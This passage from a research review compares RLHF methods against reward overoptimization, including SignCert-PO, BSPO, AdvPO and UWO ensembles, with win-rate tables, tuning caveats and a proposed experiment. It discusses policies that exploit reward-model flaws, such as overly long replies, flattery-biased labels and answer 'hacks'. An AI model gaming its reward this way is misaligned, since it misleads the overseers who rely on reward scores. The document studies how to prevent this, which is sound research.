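| BSPO | 40.4% | 78.3% | 50.0% | 63.1% | 31.3% | 43.8% |
| AdvPO | 47.0% | 58.1% | 69.1% | 90.0% | 36.0% | 48.6% |
| SignCert-PO | 60.0% | 66.0% | 72.0% | 91.2% | 48.6% | 50.8% |

SignCert-PO came first in five of the six columns, but its lead was clear only for Pythia 1B on TL;DR and Qwen 1.5B on AlpacaFarm. In the sixth column, Qwen 1.5B on TL;DR, BSPO won by 11 points and SignCert-PO finished slightly behind Dr.GRPO. BSPO's results varied the most, and with Qwen 3B it finished 27 points behind Dr.GRPO.

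Pessimism helped most where the reward model was least accurate under ordinary training. Under Dr.GRPO, the Pythia 1B reward model agreed with the gold model on only 52.9% of pairs of the policy's own replies, averaged over training, barely better than chance. With SignCert-PO at q = 0.4, the average was 62.8%. The Qwen 1.5B reward model averaged 65.8% even under Dr.GRPO, which left less room for improvement.

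On Pythia 1B, stopping Dr.GRPO at its best point would have closed most of its gap with SignCert-PO. Dr.GRPO's win rate peaked at 55.8% before falling to 21.0%, while SignCert-PO's peaked at 62.1% and ended at 60.0%. SignCert-PO therefore led by 39 points at the end but by only about 6 when each method was at its peak. Plain DPO ended at 49.2%, ahead of both BSPO and AdvPO. Dai and colleagues had found the opposite order for DPO and BSPO with a 7-billion-parameter policy, where DPO won only 26% of comparisons with BSPO. A more pessimistic relative of DPO, which trains against an adversarially chosen reward, won 30%.

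SignCert-PO also depends on the KL penalty to limit the policy. With a coefficient of 0.01 or 0.005, it prevented a collapse in gold reward over 2,000 steps and beat Dr.GRPO, but at 0.001 the gold reward collapsed under both methods.

Extra labels made as much difference as the choice of method. The Pythia 1B results above come from a reward model trained on one comparison per prompt. With five per prompt, Dr.GRPO alone reached 63.3% and the best SignCert-PO setting 68.0%. For Qwen 1.5B, the same change raised Dr.GRPO from 66.9% to 94.5%. But with 20 comparisons per prompt, the Pythia reward model seemed to overfit, and every SignCert-PO setting scored below Dr.GRPO's 64.1%. These larger-data runs used one seed each, so differences of a few points may be due to chance.

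### How far to trust the comparison

Ono and colleagues were testing their own method, and they wrote their own versions of BSPO and AdvPO because they found no public code. They describe BSPO as a constraint on the policy's updates, but the original method works through a value critic, which Dr.GRPO doesn't have. The BSPO row may therefore be poor evidence about pessimism in the critic. UWO and BSPO had only one run each outside the first two columns.

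The tuning is a bigger problem. Each method's settings were chosen for the highest gold win rate on the evaluation prompts, a score that a real team wouldn't have. SignCert-PO's win rate on TL;DR is sensitive to the choice of settings.

| Quantile q | Pythia 1B | Qwen 1.5B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 20.3% | 66.0% |
| 0.2 | 30.1% | 65.1% |
| 0.3 | 49.8% | 63.7% |
| 0.4 | 60.0% | 60.1% |
| 0.5 | 53.4% | 53.6% |

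At q = 0.2, SignCert-PO would have ranked below both BSPO and AdvPO on Pythia 1B. The best q for Pythia lowers Qwen's score by 6 points. Choosing the best of several noisy results also inflates the winner's score, as in the optimizer's curse, and SignCert-PO had the most settings to choose from, with six values of q compared with four strengths for AdvPO and three thresholds for BSPO.

The gold reward is also a model, but the ranking on Pythia 1B doesn't seem to depend on which model is used. Gemma-3-27B, a language model from a different family, ranked the five trained policies in the same order, with SignCert-PO at 43.7%, AdvPO at 25.1%, BSPO at 21.9%, Dr.GRPO at 13.3% and UWO at 3.5%. Even SignCert-PO still produced strange text, including a sample summary that is a string of fragments ending "Am worried about hurting relationship? Help!"

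All the policies in the table are small. In a single run with a 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia policy, SignCert-PO had a win rate of 89.0% and Dr.GRPO 87.3%, which is weak evidence about whether the choice of method matters at larger scales.

### Why UWO worked in one study and failed in two

The UWO result is the hardest to reconcile with earlier work. Coste and colleagues found that UWO prevented overoptimization when they added a small KL penalty. But Dai and colleagues found that the policy still overoptimized with UWO, and on Pythia 1B it ended up worse than before training. The setups differed in many ways.

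| | Coste and colleagues | Dai and colleagues | Ono and colleagues (Pythia 1B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble members | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| Size of each member | 7M to 1.3B | 774M to 2.7B | 410M or 1B |
| Policy size | 1.4B | 7B | 1B |
| Algorithm | PPO | PPO | Dr.GRPO |
| Measure of disagreement | Variance | Variance | Standard deviation |
| KL coefficient with UWO | 0.01 | None listed | None listed |
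| Training steps | 3,000, once 10,000 | About 200 | 2,000 |

The size of the ensemble members is the easiest explanation to rule out. In Coste and colleagues' PPO runs, UWO beat single reward models in 59% of comparisons when the members had 7 million parameters and in 63% when they had 1.3 billion. When Ono and colleagues replaced their 410-million-parameter members with 1-billion-parameter ones, the win rate went from 6.1% to 5.9%.

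Longer training doesn't explain the failures either. Coste and colleagues extended one experiment to 10,000 steps, with noisy labels and a KL coefficient of 0.01, and the ensembles' gold reward stayed steady. UWO failed much sooner in the other two studies. However, steps aren't directly comparable across the studies, and Dai and colleagues used a learning rate ten times as high as the other two teams. The algorithm can't be the whole explanation, because UWO failed with both PPO and Dr.GRPO.

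Ensemble size may matter more, since Coste and colleagues got clearly worse results with three members than with four or five. For normally distributed scores, a variance estimated from three members has a relative error of about 100%, compared with 71% for five. But Ahmed and colleagues curbed overoptimization with three members by using the lowest score, so three may be too few for a variance penalty but enough when the lowest score is used. All three teams in the table varied only the fine-tuning of their reward models, so none tested the more varied ensembles that come from separate pretraining.

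The missing KL penalty is the best explanation for UWO's failure in Dai and colleagues' experiments, since Coste and colleagues' UWO runs also overoptimized without one. The four reward models also seem to have shared a bias toward longer replies, because replies grew almost to the maximum length under UWO, as they did under plain PPO. Replies stayed shorter under WCO. Hahami and colleagues' formula fits these results, because it reduces to WCO when the KL coefficient is zero, and no fixed UWO weight can reproduce WCO.

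This explanation fits the Pythia 1B result less well. Dr.GRPO used a coefficient of 0.01 there, and if UWO did too, it had the same nominal protection as in Coste and colleagues' experiments. But the same coefficient restrains a policy less when the reward scores are more spread out, so the protection may have been weaker.

The task could account for the rest. Coste and colleagues used AlpacaFarm data, and in the later comparison UWO beat Dr.GRPO only in the two AlpacaFarm columns. Ensembles also did poorly on TL;DR in *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, where a penalty based on a single reward model's features beat an ensemble penalty by 64% to 26%. On the Anthropic HH dialogues, it won by only 39.5% to 31%. The single-model penalty beat plain PPO by a smaller margin on TL;DR, 50% to 30%, so the ensemble penalty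 may have done worse there than no penalty. Eisenstein and colleagues did improve TL;DR summaries with ensembles of five, but in their PPO runs they averaged the scores and subtracted nothing for disagreement.

My best guess is a missing KL penalty in one study and a poor disagreement signal on TL;DR in the other. Running five-member UWO on TL;DR with and without the KL penalty would test this directly and take little compute.

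### Combining placements

Most of the successful results came from combining methods. UWO in Coste and colleagues' PPO runs, BSPO and SignCert-PO were all used successfully with a KL penalty. Miao and colleagues describe better reward models and limits on the policy as complementary.

The gains from two remedies don't simply add up when they are combined, though. Ono and colleagues paired SignCert-PO with the off-policy correction of Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, which reweights old comparisons and retrains the reward model as the policy moves. On Pythia 1B, the correction alone raised Dr.GRPO from 21.0% to 57.6%, and SignCert-PO alone reached 60.0%. Together they reached 62.3%, so they seem to have fixed largely the same problem. The extra 2.3 points over SignCert-PO alone may be noise, because the runs with the correction used one seed and SignCert-PO's results varied by about 2 points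 between seeds.

A second layer of caution can also do harm, as it did when Xu and colleagues added a KL penalty to PET. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) reports another case, in which training on automatically checked answers was already making hacks less common. Raising the KL coefficient to 0.3 removed that benefit and cut accuracy from 97.8% to 82.1%. The penalty keeps the policy close to the starting model's mix of honest answers and hacks, which helps only if training would otherwise make that mix worse.

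### An experiment that would decide the question

All these comparisons change both where the pessimism goes and which signal triggers it. UWO relies on disagreement between models, BSPO on token probabilities, AdvPO on distance in feature space and SignCert-PO on how easily the advantage changes sign. A win for one method could come from its signal, its placement or both.

The AdvPO experiments came closest to separating the two, by applying the same uncertainty measure either to each reply or to the policy's average. But only the second version used reference replies, so that comparison is confounded too.

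A better experiment would use the same signal in all four places. BSPO's test for unfamiliar tokens would suit this well. One group of runs would lower a reply's reward for each unfamiliar token, and another would lower the critic's value estimate after each one. A third would penalize the policy directly for choosing such tokens, and a fourth would send replies that contain them to annotators. Afrin and Shihab have already run a small pilot that selects preference data for DPO, so the data version is practical. The experiment would then repeat all four groups with distance in feature space as the signal.

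Every run would use PPO, which has the value critic that the critic group needs, and every group would get the same number of labels. The data group would save half of its labels for replies the policy writes later. Each group would run with no KL penalty, with a weak one and with a strong one, all on the same schedule. The schedule matters because Ackermann and colleagues found that regularly resetting the reference policy worked better than gradually weakening the KL penalty.

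The reward models should have known faults. One set would learn from data that lacks one type of reply, another from labels that favor flattery, and a third from labels with random errors. Pessimism about unfamiliar replies should help with the first fault and do little about the second.

Each method would get the same number of tuning attempts, and the researchers would choose its settings using scores from one gold model. A different judge and a sample of human raters would score the results on new prompts. The researchers would report the peak and final scores of each run, and extend the best runs to 10,000 steps to see whether quality falls later.

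Testing two signals in four places, plus a baseline without pessimism, gives nine methods. With three KL settings and three kinds of fault, that is 81 combinations. If results vary between seeds by about 5 points, as Dr.GRPO's did on Pythia 1B, each combination needs about 16 runs for an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point difference. At the speed of those Dr.GRPO runs, 2,000 steps take about 34 GPU-hours, so the experiment would need roughly 43,000 GPU-hours, plus additional time for the critic and the longer runs.

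If the results depended mainly on the signal, placement would matter little and researchers could concentrate on finding better signals. If the same signal worked much better in one place than in the others, placement would matter in its own right, though the best place might still depend on the kind of fault.
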